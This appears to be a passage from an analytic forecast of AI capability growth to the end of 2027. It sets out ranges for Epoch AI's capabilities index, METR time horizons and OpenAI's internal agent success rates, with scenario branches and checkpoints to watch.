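The starting value is uncertain too. Epoch AI's 90% interval for 1 January runs from 166 to 176, and narrowing it to 80% leaves about 3 points below 170 and 5 above. If the two errors are independent, they combine as the root of the sum of their squares:

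- below the central forecast: √(6.7² + 3²) ≈ 7 points
- above it: √(12² + 5²) = 13 points

The range is therefore 178 to 198.

An index should be easier to predict than a single benchmark, which would justify a factor smaller than 1.8. But the line fitted to data up to summer 2024 was 17 points too low for GPT-5, a larger error than this range allows. So the range covers ordinary forecasting errors, but not another change as large as the arrival of reasoning models.

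The forecast is wrong if the highest score among models released by 31 December 2027 falls outside 178 to 198 on the old scale. Epoch AI has since changed its method, so anyone checking the forecast would first have to convert it to the new scale, using models scored under both methods. For example, if two models that used to be 10 points apart are now 8 apart, the forecast gain of 15 points becomes 12.

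### The 50% time horizon

The starting value for this illustration comes from METR's November update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report by The Information, states that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. We treat a working week here as a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

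A doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/3.6), or about 10, in a year. That gives 400 hours, or ten working weeks. The seven-month doubling time from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, and a horizon of 130 hours.

The central value should be consistent with the forecast for the index. Cotra's two forecasts in January 2026 were not consistent with each other. At five ECI points per doubling, a gain of 15 points is three doublings, so the central forecast is 40 × 2³ = 320 hours, or eight working weeks. Three doublings a year means one every four months, which is between the two trends and closer to the recent one.

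Applying the factor of 1.8 to the growth gives 1.7 to 5.4 doublings. The error in the starting value is larger here than for the index. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, its estimates rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, but fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. These changes equal 0.63, 0.15, −0.62 and −1.22 doublings. Their typical size is 0.76, so an 80% range extends about one doubling either way. The new suite also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days, which raised the implied yearly growth from 10-fold to 17-fold even though the models were the same. Some choices in the analysis matter less. For instance, METR reports that capping task lengths at eight hours lowers 50% horizons by only 10 to 15%.

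Combining the two errors as before gives a range of 1.3 to 5.6 doublings, or about 100 to 1,900 hours. The upper end is close to a full working year. The range is wide, but it excludes a horizon that stays at one or two weeks.

METR may measure a model long after its release or skip it, so the rule for a miss has to allow for gaps in the data. The forecast misses if the longest horizon METR publishes by 31 March 2028 for a model released in 2027 is outside the range. If METR publishes nothing for models from the second half of 2027, the question is void. A result such as "at least 150 hours" leaves the question open, because the true value could be inside the range or above it.

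### OpenAI's success rate on short research tasks

OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. A straight line through these two figures rises 3.3 percentage points a month and reaches 100% by March 2028.

The log-odds used earlier for benchmark scores avoid this problem. They are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the number of successes per failure. The odds can rise without limit while the percentage stays below 100%. When log-odds rise in a straight line, the odds grow by the same factor every month.

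| | Success rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 0.30 | −1.21 |
| October 2026 | 46% | 0.85 | −0.16 |
| October 2027 (extrapolated) | 84% | 5.1 | 1.64 |

The log-odds rose by 1.05 in seven months, so at the same rate they would rise by 1.80 in twelve. Adding 1.80 to −0.16 gives 1.64, which corresponds to a success rate of 84%. The forecast is for October 2027 because OpenAI published its October 2026 figures in November, and a similar delay would make next year's figures available before the closing date.

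A line through two points always fits them exactly, so there is no scatter from which to estimate an error. The tasks of four to eight hours show how unreliable such a line is. Agents' success rate on them rose from 13% to 35%, and the same method gives 83% for October 2027, almost as high as for the shorter tasks. The two lines cross by the end of December 2027, after which agents would do better on long tasks than on short ones. That could only happen if researchers chose the tasks very selectively, so at least one of the lines will probably bend.

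There is no error estimate here, so the range again uses the factor of 1.8. A rise of 1.0 in log-odds gives 70%, and a rise of 3.2 gives 96%. Two other problems mainly affect the lower end. First, some requests may be impossible for any agent. If one in ten is, fitting the line to the rest lowers the forecast from 84% to 79%. Second, researchers may start to delegate harder work. TechRadar reports success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure, so if a fifth of all requests moved from the first category to the second, the average would fall by 5 points. The illustration therefore lowers the bottom of the range to 65%.

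If OpenAI still uses the same method, a result outside 65 to 96% counts as a miss. If it changes the method again and recalculates the October 2026 rate, the forecast becomes six times the odds implied by the new rate. For example, a starting rate of 50% would give a forecast of 86%.

### Why the three results are not independent evidence

| Quantity | Starting value | Central forecast | 80% range |
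|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ECI score, December 2027 | 170 | 185 | 178–198 |
| Longest 50% time horizon, December 2027 | 40 hours | 320 hours | 100–1,900 hours |
| OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks, October 2027 | 46% | 84% | 65–96% |

All three depend on the same few developers, the growth of their computing power, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The forecasts also share assumptions. The central estimate of time-horizon growth comes from the index, and the factor of 1.8 comes from the same five benchmarks in all three cases. The ranges are therefore rough, and all of them are too narrow if the factor is too small.

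For this reason, a forecaster cannot average the three forecasts and claim a much smaller error. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the three would be worth only 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent forecasts. Three misses in the same direction next year should likewise count as little more than one. If the errors were independent and each range really had an 80% chance of containing the result, all three forecasts would miss less than 1% of the time (0.2³). If the errors were perfectly correlated, all three would miss 20% of the time.

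OpenAI's success rate is still worth tracking separately because it comes from real requests, so it can show a gap between benchmark results and useful work that the other two would not.

### Conditions that would change the forecast

The next table shows how each branch changes the central values. The branches have no probabilities attached because nobody has a record of comparable years from which to derive them.

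| Branch | ECI | 50% horizon | OpenAI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 185 | 320 hours | 84% |
| AI-assisted research raises the whole frontier to 1.9 times the pace | 199 | 2,100 hours | 96% |
| Training compute grows 2.5-fold instead of fivefold | 182 | 210 hours | 78% |
| All developers pause training for three months | 181 | 190 hours | 77% |
| All developers withhold new models for three months | 181 | 190 hours | 84% |

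**Faster research.** This branch multiplies each gain by 1.9, which puts the results at or just above the top of the ranges. It may count some progress twice, because OpenAI's rise from March to October already includes any help its agents gave to research. METR's staff also considered a ratio of 1.3 plausible, which would give about 190 points and 600 hours.

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested how much more a newer model helps than an older one. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-times speed-up between models released about four months apart. But the study counted only active human time, and a project that spends half its time waiting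 for experiments would become only 1.3 times as fast. Making a script faster is also unusually easy to check.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in the company's safety rules. Infobae also describes an internal OpenAI poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024.

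**A shortage of compute or power** might limit growth in training compute to 2.5-fold a year. If methods become six times as efficient each year, about 80% of the usual gain would remain, as calculated earlier. The table uses that share for all three quantities. The effect on OpenAI's success rate is the least certain, since a company short of chips could either give its agents less computing time per task or train fewer models. A shortage that began next summer would mostly affect the models of 2028.

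**Pausing or withholding.** Developers have already paused training in 2026, and some of their leaders want to go further. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Fortune, 2026).

A pause in training delays all three quantities. The pause in the table removes a quarter of the year's progress, but a partial pause would remove less because researchers use the idle chips for other work. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models on 7 August. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59%, while the amount used on other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra models had been using about a quarter of all computing power for reinforcement learning, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Restricting one class of model can therefore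 delay the flagship while the company's other models improve faster.

If developers finish models but withhold them, the public ECI and time horizon stop rising, but OpenAI's success rate continues to rise because its researchers already use the unreleased models. A growing gap between OpenAI's figures and the public ones would be a sign of this branch.

Branches can also occur together and offset each other. Nine months of progress at 1.33 times the usual pace, followed by a three-month pause, would leave the index at the forecast value of 185. The forecast would be correct even though progress had not been steady, and someone who extended the same line to 2028 could be far off. Anyone checking the forecast should therefore record when training runs ended as well as the final scores.

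### What the numbers mean for actual tasks

A 50% horizon of 320 hours can be converted into stricter success rates with the slope used earlier for METR's curve. In the central case, at the end of 2027, the best released model would

- succeed about half the time on well-specified software tasks that take a skilled programmer eight weeks
- succeed four times out of five on tasks of two weeks
- succeed 19 times out of 20 on tasks of about two working days.

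At the bottom of the range, the 80% figure would be about three working days instead of two weeks. These forecasts apply only to tasks with complete instructions and a program that checks the result. A specialist might finish such tasks in far less time.

Inside OpenAI, agents would finish about five out of six requests that take a person two to four hours, compared with just under half now. Researchers would still have to check the results, since they can't know in advance which requests will fail. But checking would become a smaller part of the effort of delegating.

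None of this can be extended to work that depends on judgement, such as choosing a research question or designing a good experiment. In November, no model passed METR's test of evaluation design or met Epoch AI's employee standard, which is the subject of Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Forecasters therefore have no starting value from which to calculate growth.

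The forecast therefore contains no number for such work, though this is not a prediction that models will remain bad at it. Infobae describes an early sign of change at OpenAI, where one pretraining researcher had the main idea for an improvement that began to work well only after Codex suggested a modification. Another admitted having no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

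### What to look for by June 2027

Several observations could justify changing the forecast before the middle of the year:

- **New records on the ECI.** On the public trend, the record should be around 174 at the end of March and 177 or 178 at the end of June. At 1.9 times that pace, it would be 177 and 184. In March the difference is about as large as the error in one model's score, so a single high result should change little. By June the two paths should be distinguishable.
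- **A third figure from OpenAI.** The line in log-odds gives 68% for April 2027. A result below 58% or above 81% would mean that the success rate is heading out of the range from growth error alone. Separate trends for each kind of task would be even more useful, because they would show whether researchers had merely changed what they delegate.
- **METR's next horizons.** A model released at the end of April should have a 50% horizon of about 80 hours. If METR also times people on tasks of several weeks, and models do much better or worse than with estimated times, the starting value has to change as well as the growth rate.
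- **The next large training runs.** Epoch AI expects the expansion of Colossus 2 in February. If it slipped to July, a 100-day run would end in October, and with four months of further training and testing the model would come out in 2028.
- **Pretraining losses.** thezvi notes that OpenAI's next internal model has a lower loss than GPT-6.2. If OpenAI releases it and its index score is no higher than the trend predicts, the lower loss is no reason to raise the forecast. A score far above the trend would be a reason, especially if another developer's model soon matched it.
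- **Evidence of acceleration outside Anthropic.** OpenAI's internal version of the index has been rising by 16.4 points a year. A rate well above 20 would make the faster branch more plausible for the whole frontier. So would a larger version of METR's pilot study with similar results on several kinds of research.
- **Pauses and unexplained gaps.** An announced pause in training should lower all three forecasts in proportion to its length and to the share of training it covers. If six months pass without a new leader on the index, a forecaster should first find out whether companies are withholding finished models, and only then reduce the growth rate.
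- **A first success in judgement.** If METR's staff accept even one evaluation designed by a model, or a model meets Epoch AI's employee standard, forecasters will have a starting value for work that now has none. They will need at least one more result before they can estimate a growth rate.
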